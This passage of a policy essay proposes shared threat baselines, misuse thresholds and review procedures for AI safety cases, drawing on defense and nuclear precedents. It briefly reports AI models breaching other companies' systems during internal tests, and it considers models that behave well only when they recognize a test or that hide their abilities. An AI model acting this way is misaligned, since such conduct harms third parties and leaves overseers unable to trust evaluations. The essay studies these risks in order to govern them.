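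All four sets of rules give some weight to this reasoning. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and few protections when it decides whether a release is acceptable. OpenAI can adjust its requirements, as long as overall risk does not increase. The EU code exempts a developer from its commitment to secure a model against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. If Anthropic relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report when the argument plays a major part in the decision.

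There is a good case for taking other models into account. If attackers can download an equally capable model for free, withholding a new one does little to stop them and denies its benefits to everyone else. Guarding the weights of an inferior model against theft would also waste money that could protect a better one.

Every developer can excuse a release by saying that it adds little risk, but if three companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, together they add three points. Two models with similar test scores may also have different strengths, so an attacker who can use both may succeed where either alone would not be enough. A hosted model that works immediately may help a novice more than a downloadable one that needs expensive computers and some expertise to run.

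One way to limit this effect is to compare a model with a fixed point in the past. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model can replace experts a team would otherwise need, and suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 then does not make Anthropic's model look less helpful to an attacker. This comparison helps show how much AI has changed the danger overall, but not how much difference one more release would make. For that, a developer needs a current estimate of what rival models can do, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a high estimate.

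## Who could produce and validate a threat baseline for AI

A developer would find it harder to pick a convenient estimate of its rivals' models if one outside organization wrote the estimate and another checked it. The Pentagon divides this work into several parts, and each has a plausible counterpart for AI.

| Part of the defense system | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Threat module | An assessment of one kind of misuse, such as cyberattack, fraud or biological misuse |
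| VOLT report | An assessment of what the modules mean for one AI product and its users |
| Producer (service intelligence center) | Specialists in one kind of misuse who do not work for a developer |
| Validator (DIA) | A body that did not write the assessment and has no stake in the product |
| Request queue (COLISEUM) | One ranked list of questions from developers and regulators |
| Controlled library | Public summaries, with the sensitive evidence open only to approved readers |

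Some of these counterparts partly exist, mostly in Britain, but they do not yet form a service that a developer could cite in a safety case.

### What a threat module would contain

Each kind of misuse needs its own module because the available evidence differs so much between them. Fraud is common, and banks and police hear from its victims, although they may not know whether the criminal used AI. Biological attacks are so rare that analysts must rely mainly on experiments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one in which non-experts planned how to produce live virus in a laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did the laboratory work themselves, and AI made no clear difference to how many finished. A biological module would report both results,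 so a developer could not cite only the one that suited it.

A module needs at least six entries: the actors, their tools, the uses of AI that analysts have observed, a forecast, the analysts' confidence and an expiry date. The closest existing document is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The NCSC expected only highly capable states to exploit AI fully in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial or open-weight models, and skilled criminals to get around safeguards and sell the resulting tools to beginners.

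In the example below, the first and third entries come from the NCSC, and the second comes from AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last three entries are invented.

| Entry | Example for a cyberattack module |
|---|---|
| Actors | Capable states, skilled criminals, and novices who buy ready-made tools |
| Tools | The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and a long attempt at a simulated attack with one costs about $46 |
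| Observed use | Scouting targets, finding software flaws, deceiving staff, writing simple malware and sorting stolen data |
| Forecast | Within a year, a novice will probably be able to attack a small company without an expert's help |
| Confidence | Moderate, because few tests include people defending the network |
| Expiry date | Three months for tools, a year for actors |

The confidence entry would keep the caveats with the figures. AISI considers its simulated attacks weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A developer who copied "four to seven months" into a safety case without these caveats would repeat the mistake that intelligence officials feared at the Missile Defense Agency.

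The actors entry should also estimate how many people might try. In a weapons program, one missile type with enough range can defeat an aircraft, but AI misuse involves many attackers, mostly not states. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If cheaper tools attract 3,000 people, it rises to about 95%, even though nobody has become more skilled. A threshold for a model's capability would not reflect this change.

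Analysts cannot follow thousands of criminals the way they follow a few foreign missile programs, but they can describe classes of attacker, as the NCSC does, and watch the much smaller number of models and services that most attackers use. This works less well for biological misuse, where one unusually skilled person could matter more than the class average. A list of only human attackers may also be incomplete. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

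### Why each entry needs its own expiry date

The NCSC's 2025 assessment judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely up to 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The model broke into it without human help in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

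This does not prove the forecast wrong. The network was a simulation, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and real attackers may not have had access to a model as good. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" also means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so analysts should expect about three in ten events with that rating to happen. But a developer whose safety case still assumed that every advanced attack needed a skilled person would have had good reason to reconsider that assumption. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

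The NCSC published its first assessment of AI and cyberattacks in January 2024 and its third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), in November 2026. The gaps between editions were 16 and 18 months, shorter than the two years DIA allows for a module but long enough for several generations of AI models. Less than a month after the third edition, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Even a single model can change between assessments. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved, in three of ten attempts, a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

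If each entry in a module had its own expiry date, analysts could replace the tools entry while keeping a description of criminal groups that was still accurate. With one date for the whole module, they would either rewrite stable material too often or leave old test scores in place too long.

### From modules to a report on one product

As with a VOLT report, somebody would have to work out what the modules mean for each product. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and argues that its safeguards matter because attackers cannot download an equally capable model. If the company's model is eight months old, AISI's gap of four to seven months suggests that attackers probably can. If it is two months old, the argument may hold for another two to five months. AISI warns that its measured gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances of spring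 2026, so the company could not safely set a fixed expiry date for the argument and stop checking.

The same model might need a different report if the company also sold it to a bank for use only by verified employees. Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders would then matter more than anonymous novices. The developer is the natural author of these reports because it knows its customers and safeguards. The modules would limit its freedom to choose favorable facts, but it could still leave out an inconvenient module or misread one, so a validator would need to check its selection and reasoning.

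Developers would also ask questions that no module answered, and specialists could not answer them all at once. The audits of missile defense showed the problems with keeping requests separate and unranked. Ranking is harder when the requests come from competing companies instead of offices within one department, since every company will call its own request urgent. Whoever manages the requests could give priority to questions that affect many safety cases or the most severe harms, regardless of who asked. The manager would also have to hide which company asked each question, because a question about a particular skill might reveal what the company planned to release.

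### Bodies that could produce the modules

AISI is the strongest candidate to write the tools entries. In its first two years it tested more than 30 leading systems, and its tests covered abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology as well as the strength of safeguards. But it warns that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", and testing a model can't show who will use it or why. The NCSC can supply more information about users and their motives because it has access to intelligence on attackers. The two already work together, and AISI consulted the NCSC when it designed its harder simulated networks.

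They lack good information on incidents that did not become public. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government is considering how organizations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reports would improve the entry on observed use, especially if investigators recorded which model the attacker used.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also published tests of Chinese models that could help with entries on tools. The government's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security and the national cyber director's office lead a center for sharing AI threat information, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*.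 But the most important new power went elsewhere in June 2026, when the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold for special treatment.

The NSA knows more than CAISI about foreign hackers, so it could write a better account of state attackers. But its new task is to classify models, which is different from describing the threat around them. Under the order, the agencies should share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no clear right to the information it needs for its safety case.

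The *International AI Safety Report* covers a wider range of evidence. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from representatives of about 30 countries, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. It describes where researchers disagree and does not recommend policies. This makes it useful for finding evidence a national agency may have overlooked. But it covers all of general-purpose AI and relies on published work, so it is too broad and too slow to replace a module on, say, the cost of attacking a company network in December.

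In defense, the organization that buys a weapon and the one that assesses the threat belong to the same government. The Pentagon can order its analysts to support a program and the program's managers to use their report. An AI developer is usually a private company with customers in many countries, and an intelligence agency may have no duty to warn it. A government also might not want to help a foreign developer, or might exaggerate the danger of a foreign rival's model.

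Governments already give private companies threat assessments. In June 2026, agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued a joint warning to businesses and governments about AI and cyber risk (summarized in Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). Joint modules would be harder for one government to slant toward its own companies, although allies can share blind spots. A regulator could then require developers to use the relevant module or explain why they disagreed with it. Such a rule would fit naturally under the duty in the EU's code to say when a risk argument would stop holding.

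### Models that competitors have not released

A developer can test a rival's public models but usually not the ones the rival is still building. Those models can become part of the threat if the rival releases them soon, if thieves copy their weights, or if an employee misuses them. They may also help the rival build better models. AISI told the prime minister in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence suggested this was speeding up development (letter quoted from a parliamentary hearing in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

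Competitors will not normally show each other unreleased models, but they may show them to a government tester. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Under the US order, the government may get access to covered models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. A tester who sees several companies' models could warn every developer that a model will probably pass an important threshold soon, without saying whose it is.

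Even if warnings were anonymous, outsiders might guess which company prompted one, because only a few can build the strongest models. The tester could reduce this risk by issuing warnings on a fixed schedule. A greater problem is that the US framework is voluntary and concerns models on their way to release, so a company might keep its most dangerous model for internal use and never offer it for testing. The baseline should list the companies that gave access, because the lack of a warning about an untested model is not evidence that the model is weak.

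### Checking assessments that are partly secret

AISI has already acted as a kind of validator. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and AISI said its own results supported that rating. But AISI confirmed only what the model could do, not OpenAI's assumptions about attackers. It also shouldn't be the only validator of tools entries it wrote.

The US arrangement has the same weakness. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on covered models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with "no outside validation". It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory,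 assess models independently. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Such centers could also validate threat modules, although they would still depend on the government agencies that fund them. The Aerospace Corporation's article on missile defense simulations suggests that a center can be close to an agency and still expose a problem. Even so, a validator would be safer with funding that the producer could not cut. An extra review would take time, so producers might need to issue urgent warnings before it is finished and mark them as unvalidated.

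Secrecy limits who can do this checking. The White House finalized its voluntary tests in August 2026, but an official gave Reuters no immediate details of the measures or how the government would report results. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid criticism that they had revealed very little about how they tested models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). If an assessment is secret, a developer can't responsibly base a safety case on it, and independent researchers can't find its errors.

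Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of which safeguards fail would help attackers. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests. But governments can often publish a judgment while protecting the evidence. When British officials released the 2025 cyber assessment, the minister Pat McFadden described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. An AI threat library could similarly publish a judgment, for example that no downloadable model can break into a well-defended network, along with its date, confidence level and validator. Only cleared reviewers would see the test.

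Outsiders could also judge the producer by its record. Suppose it published 40 forecasts that an event was "unlikely", using the British scale. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about 10 to 14 of those events should happen. If 25 happened, users would know that the analysts had been too optimistic, without seeing the classified evidence. The library would therefore need to keep expired modules after replacing them. This check would take a long time for rare disasters, so biological modules would depend more on expert review.

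### What companies could share with each other

Developers see some misuse before anyone else does. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Such reports are good evidence that attackers have tried a method, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because they cover only cases that a company detected and chose to publish, and leave out people who use downloaded models.

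An AI developer may not recognize an attack that is spread across several companies' services. For example, a criminal might ask one developer's model to find a business's suppliers, another's to write a routine-looking invoice, and a third's to clone an executive's voice. Each request looks fairly ordinary to the developer that receives it, but an analyst with all three records would see preparations for fraud.

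The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could help assemble these records. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is better suited to supplying evidence than to validating a module, because its members would have a stake in the result. The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models do not belong to it, so it lacks direct information from some of the companies that matter most for the tools entry.

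Sharing can create antitrust problems, because competitors that exchange release dates and test results for future models may end up coordinating their products, or at least be accused of it. Cautious lawyers may advise a company to share nothing. But US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break the law, and Congress included an antitrust exemption for such exchanges in a 2015 law that had an expiry date. These precedents cover information such as the signs of a known attack, which is far less commercially sensitive than the capabilities of an unreleased product.

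Companies could therefore share reports of confirmed misuse with each other, and give information about future models only to a government tester. The tester would combine this information with other evidence and remove names before updating the library. Each developer would then decide on its own whether to delay a release, so developers could use the same threat baseline without agreeing to act together.

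### Shared baselines for nuclear plants and software flaws

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design basis threat" for nuclear plants, a description of the attackers that their security must defeat. The public rule includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Approved people at the plants receive more precise, restricted details. Private operators must meet this standard but do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's responsibility. A government and a private company can therefore use the same threat baseline, as long as the rules establish who must deal with each kind of attacker.

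The nuclear case also shows how the protected industry can influence the threat estimate. In 2006 GAO reported that the commission's staff had changed parts of a draft after the industry objected to certain weapons in it. GAO warned that this made the estimate look as if it were based on what plants could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists could do. For AI, the specialists should finish their estimate before anyone discusses the cost of better safeguards. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft, but the library should record any change they request.

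Software offers a faster and more open example. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it and defenders can take a clear action in response. The 2021 directive that created the catalog normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months for older ones. Private companies do not have to follow the directive, but they can use the catalog to decide what to fix first.

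A similar catalog of confirmed ways to misuse AI would work well for cyberattacks and fraud, where attackers try many times and leave evidence. Developers could test their own safeguards against each new method. The catalog would work poorly for biological misuse, because the first confirmed case might be a catastrophe. Specialists would instead have to describe a plausible attacker in advance, as the nuclear regulator does, and they might never learn whether they chose the right one.

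## Thresholds, lead times and reviews for deployed AI systems

Even with an accurate threat baseline, an AI developer would not know how far the threat can grow before its safety case fails. Weapons programs derive such thresholds, called critical intelligence parameters (CIPs), from a weapon's requirements. A developer could derive a similar threshold from the amount of misuse its safety case allows.

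### A worked example for misuse

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells access to a model that could help people carry out one kind of serious attack. Its safety case claims that the model will contribute to no more than 0.1 successful attacks a year on average, or one every ten years. The company estimates the rate by multiplying three numbers:

expected successful misuses a year = attempts × share that safeguards miss × chance of success

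Suppose 200 people a year try to use the model for an attack. The safeguards miss 1% of them, and each person who gets through has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successful misuses is 200 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.04 a year, which is well below the limit.

The company controls the share of attempts that its safeguards miss, but the number of attempts and their chance of success depend mostly on the outside world. Multiplying 200 attempts a year by a 0.02 chance of success gives an outside figure of 4, the number of successful attacks a year that the company would expect if the model had no safeguards. As long as the safeguards miss only 1% of attempts, the outside figure can rise to the breach level of 10 (0.1 ÷ 0.01) before the company exceeds its limit of 0.1.

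If the outside figure doubles every eight months, it will rise from 4 to the breach point of 10 in 8 × log₂(10 ÷ 4), or about 10.6, months. If the company needs three months to build and test better safeguards, it must start when the figure reaches an alert level of 10 ÷ 2^(3/8), or about 7.7, which will happen in about 7.6 months.

Better safeguards would only delay the breach. Halving the share they miss would raise the breach level from 10 to 20, which the outside figure would reach eight months after reaching 10. To stay within its limit while the threat kept growing, the company would have to halve the share again every eight months.

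The company's own records can help it estimate the number of attempts. If the safeguards block 198 people a year and tests suggest that they miss 1%, about 200 people a year are trying. The chance of success is harder to estimate, and the company has to rely on laboratory trials, expert judgment and threat modules.

The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes a more detailed calculation. It estimates how much extra time a novice would need to get past the safeguards and how long novices would keep trying. It then multiplies the number of successes by the damage each would cause, and subtracts the harm that people would have caused without the model. The extra detail makes the result more realistic, but the result also depends on a larger number of uncertain estimates.

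### How long a review can take

The Pentagon's 2018 manual allowed 75 days to settle a CIP breach. That is about 2% of the 11.5 years before the breach in the radar example, but about 23% of the 10.6 months in the misuse example.

The alert level has to allow time for the review as well as the repair. Adding a 75-day review to the seven-year upgrade in the radar example lowers the alert level only from 457 to 454 kilometers, but adding it to the three-month repair in the misuse example lowers the level from 7.7 to 6.2, which the outside figure reaches after about five months. If the company did not allow for the review, its new safeguards would arrive two and a half months after the breach.

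| Doubling time of the outside figure | Time until the breach | Alert level for a three-month repair, without a review | Share of the time a 75-day review would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.3 months | 5.9 | 47% |
| 8 months | 10.6 months | 7.7 | 23% |
| 12 months | 15.9 months | 8.4 | 16% |
| 24 months | 31.7 months | 9.2 | 8% |

Safeguards can also fail suddenly while the outside threat stays the same. In a simulation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a jailbreak defeats every safeguard at once, but the risk takes three months to pass its limit because novices need time to turn the model's help into an attack. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict the model within one month. This deadline is arbitrary, though short enough in this case. It would be far too long if the jailbreak let a user cause great harm within days, as it might in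 a cyberattack.

### Withdrawing a model

AI companies have one large advantage over weapons programs: a company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter, close accounts or switch the model off within days, for every customer at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its most advanced models over national security concerns. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department ended the restrictions on June 30 after a review. An air force could ground a fleet as quickly, but it would lose the aircraft's protection while waiting for an upgrade.

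Withdrawal is better as a backup for a late repair than as a reason to postpone the repair. If withdrawal takes three days, the company in the misuse example could wait until the outside figure reached 9.9 and still act before the breach, but its estimate of the threat may be months old. People who have already obtained dangerous help will keep it. The company would also be under pressure to delay withdrawal, because legitimate customers would lose a service they depend on.

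Downloadable weights are the exception because developers lose control of them once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. If the company in the example published its weights, its safeguards could miss close to 100% of attempts, and the expected number of successful misuses could approach 4 a year, or 40 times the limit.

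The developer of an open-weight model must therefore judge the future threat before release. If the outside figure doubled every eight months for three years, it would grow almost 23-fold. At that rate, a model that was barely acceptable at release would soon be far over the limit, although growth might slow as attackers moved to newer models. The Pentagon's rule on looking ten years past a weapon's first use is more relevant to open-weight models than to hosted ones, because releasing the weights is so hard to reverse.

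Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company considers whether the outside world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe. The company releases models in stages and can stop before the last stage if early users find a serious danger.

### When a system raises the threat against itself

A deployed AI model can help attackers develop new capabilities, whereas an aircraft may provoke an enemy into building a better missile but does not help the enemy's engineers design it. People can use the model to write attack tools, improve other models or learn skills they will keep after the company closes their accounts. A popular model may also give more people the idea of attempting an attack, and its users may find jailbreaks that a small test team missed.

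The calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* leaves out most of this feedback. It assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, and its simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change their number or timing. A developer could compensate by assuming more attempts than it expects, but it would need some idea of how strong the feedback is.

Suppose a jailbreak for the example company's model spreads online. The share of attempts that the safeguards miss rises from 1% to 2%, and the news attracts another 200 attackers. The expected number of successful misuses is now 400 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.16 a year, which is over the limit. But the outside figure is 400 × 0.02, or 8. An analyst still using the breach level of 10, which was calculated for a 1% miss rate, would report no breach. At 2%, the correct breach level is 5.

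The company would therefore have to tell whoever watches the threshold each time its safeguards became weaker or stronger. Weapons programs have a similar duty when an aircraft turns out to be more visible to radar than its designers planned, but people find new jailbreaks much more often. The feedback can also be useful, because restricting a model that is causing part of the growth in the threat may slow that growth.

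Sometimes the developer's own system is the attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same month, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for risks such as AI models tampering with an organization's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests.

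### The dispute over marginal risk

Suppose a rival of the example company publishes a downloadable model that is equally helpful and has no safeguards, and half of the 200 attackers switch to it. The expected number of successful attacks a year using the company's own model falls to 100 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02. But the attackers who switched cause an expected 100 × 0.02, or 2, successful attacks a year, so the total rises about 50-fold, from 0.04 to 2.02.

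The company could now let its safeguards miss 5% of attempts instead of 1% and still meet its limit of 0.1. An updated threat baseline can therefore loosen the requirements of an AI safety case as well as tighten them. Whether developers should relax their safeguards in such cases is part of a wider dispute about marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what would exist without it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues for considering what rivals do. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The newer policy says that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on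 advanced models.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model creates more risk than existing tools do, a focus that helps companies concentrate on dangers they can reduce. In the example, halving the share of attempts that the company's safeguards miss would reduce expected attacks from 2.02 to 2.01 a year. The company might prevent more harm by spending the same money on helping defenders.

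Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, agree that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using competitors' models as the point of comparison. They found that at least six companies had policies that referred to it, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weak will leave the total risk from misuse unchanged only under certain conditions:

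- Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them.
- They must be able to switch to it easily.
- They must gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accident risk is even less likely to stay the same. If a company's model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a rival's equally bad model does not protect the company's users. Companies also struggle to judge the abilities of their own models, let alone a rival's hidden safeguards.

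A developer can also make any large increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps, according to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%. The third developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points, although nobody would call the total acceptable.

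*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the related point that comparing each new model with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Developers do not consistently explain what they are comparing a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that they specify whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that already includes the most dangerous models available.

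Besides requiring that overall risk not rise, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* would require the company to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, announce that it was relaxing its requirements, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is weak when the rival has no safeguards, since almost any would be stronger. How far OpenAI could relax its requirements would then depend mostly on the judgment about overall risk, which is the condition outsiders would find hardest to check.

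The critics are right that marginal risk is a poor limit on danger, because every company can stay within its own limit while the total risk keeps growing. But it is still useful for deciding which safeguards are worth their cost. Developers should report both the added risk and the total, as Anthropic's risk reports do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company that considers marginal risk can also hold back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

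### Premises without an agreed measure

Radar engineers share a unit of distance and a method for calculating detection range, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about dangerous capabilities. In comments on a proposed framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Under the framework, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop such methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure.

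A threshold can also leave the attacker's skill unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets. If a company's threshold does not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, the company may test it with novices and underestimate what an expert could do. Readers could then disagree about whether the same test result crosses the threshold.

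Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define one. The company revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". One version depends on AI doubling the rate of progress. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI tools only offset a slowdown that had other causes. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without the tools, so even a precise definition leaves a lot to judgment.

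Uncertainty can also be larger than the change analysts are looking for. In the novice laboratory trial, for example, the confidence interval for AI's effect on success covered an 11-fold range. In the misuse example, the outside figure would take more than two years to grow 11-fold. A company at least as uncertain about the chance of success as the trial was about AI's effect could not tell whether the breach was a year away or had already happened.

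For such premises, an observable event may be a better trigger than a number. A developer could promise a review if a company starts selling automated laboratory work without checking its customers, or if a downloadable model completes a named test without human help. People can usually agree on whether such events have happened, although the events do not measure the risk. The developer would still need to explain in advance why each event matters, because otherwise it could dismiss the event when it happened.

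### Premises about a model's own goals

Some premises concern the model itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* includes the premise that the model will behave in use as it does in tests. If the model behaved well only when it recognized a test, the results would be misleading even if every assumption about human attackers were correct. An intelligence agency could not confirm or refute this premise by watching criminals or rival companies.

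Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden goals of their own in most situations. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behavior, the way the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, or that their tendencies change suddenly as they become larger.

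An enemy can also deceive analysts, but the analysts can check its radar signals against photographs and reports from spies. Most of the evidence about a model's goals comes from the model's behavior and its developer's records, so one flaw may affect all of it. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that people should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

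A developer should therefore review these premises when it changes its training methods or finds either signs that a model can tell when it is being tested or an unexplained action in its records. The reviewers need access to the model and to people who know how tests can fail. A threat library that covers incidents at other companies can still help. If one company catches its model hiding its abilities, others that train models in a similar way have a reason to check theirs.

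### A review procedure for AI

A review procedure for external premises could reuse much of the Pentagon's breach review, adjusted because the threat changes faster and more companies are involved. The rules below are a proposal.

| Part | Proposed rule | Borrowed or new |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organization that writes the threat baseline notifies developers and regulators at the alert level and at the breach level | Borrowed from the intelligence centers' forecasts and notices |
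| Deployments covered | Reviewers check every product whose safety case relies on the same premise | Borrowed from the joint review, but new in covering competitors |
| Interim restrictions | At a breach, each developer applies limits that it prepared in advance | New |
| Deadline | The review may use a tenth of the expected time until the breach, and never more than 75 days | The 75-day limit is borrowed, but the link to the threat's speed is new |
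| Outcomes | Better safeguards, narrower access, withdrawal, action by others, a justified new threshold, or acceptance of the risk for a fixed period | Mostly borrowed |
| Relaxed safeguards | An outside reviewer must agree, after considering the total risk | New |
| Public record | The date, premise, products and outcome are public unless they would help an attacker | New |

The developer should not be the only one who can give notice, because notice would then depend on the developer reporting problems with its own product. It should still have to report new jailbreaks and misuse that outsiders cannot see. Other companies and independent researchers could also submit evidence, but the organization responsible for the baseline would decide whether the evidence justified a notice.

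Regulators would need an index of the premises in each safety case to find the affected products. If the chance of a successful biological attack rose, reviewers could check older models that companies still sell as well as their newest ones. A single review would save each company from repeating the same research, and reviewers could add up the risks from all the products. Each company could keep its customer records and unreleased models confidential.

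In the misuse example, a tenth of the time until the breach is about 32 days. The alert level for a 32-day review and a three-month repair would be about 7.0. If the outside figure doubled every four months instead, the reviewers would have 16 days. In the radar example, a tenth of the time until the breach would be more than a year, so the 75-day limit would apply.

Suppose an automated laboratory opens to anyone, and the chance of success in the misuse example rises from 2% to 10%. The outside figure rises from 4 to 20, passing the alert and breach levels at once. The expected number of successful misuses becomes 0.2 a year, twice the limit. The company immediately turns on a stricter filter that reduces the share of attempts its safeguards miss from 1% to 0.4%, which brings the expected number down to 0.08. The filter also blocks some biology students' harmless questions, so the company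 has a reason to help finish the review quickly.

The best long-term solution may then lie outside the AI company. If the laboratory agrees to check its customers and their orders, the chance of success may fall back toward 2%, and the company can remove the stricter filter. If the laboratory refuses, regulators may have to act, or every affected AI company may have to improve its safeguards. A review that covered only one model would probably miss the cheaper solution.

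Accepting the risk should be harder for an AI company than for an air force, because many of the possible victims have no connection to the company and never agreed to the risk. An outside body should therefore have to approve the decision, and its approval should expire after a few months so that the decision isn't forgotten.

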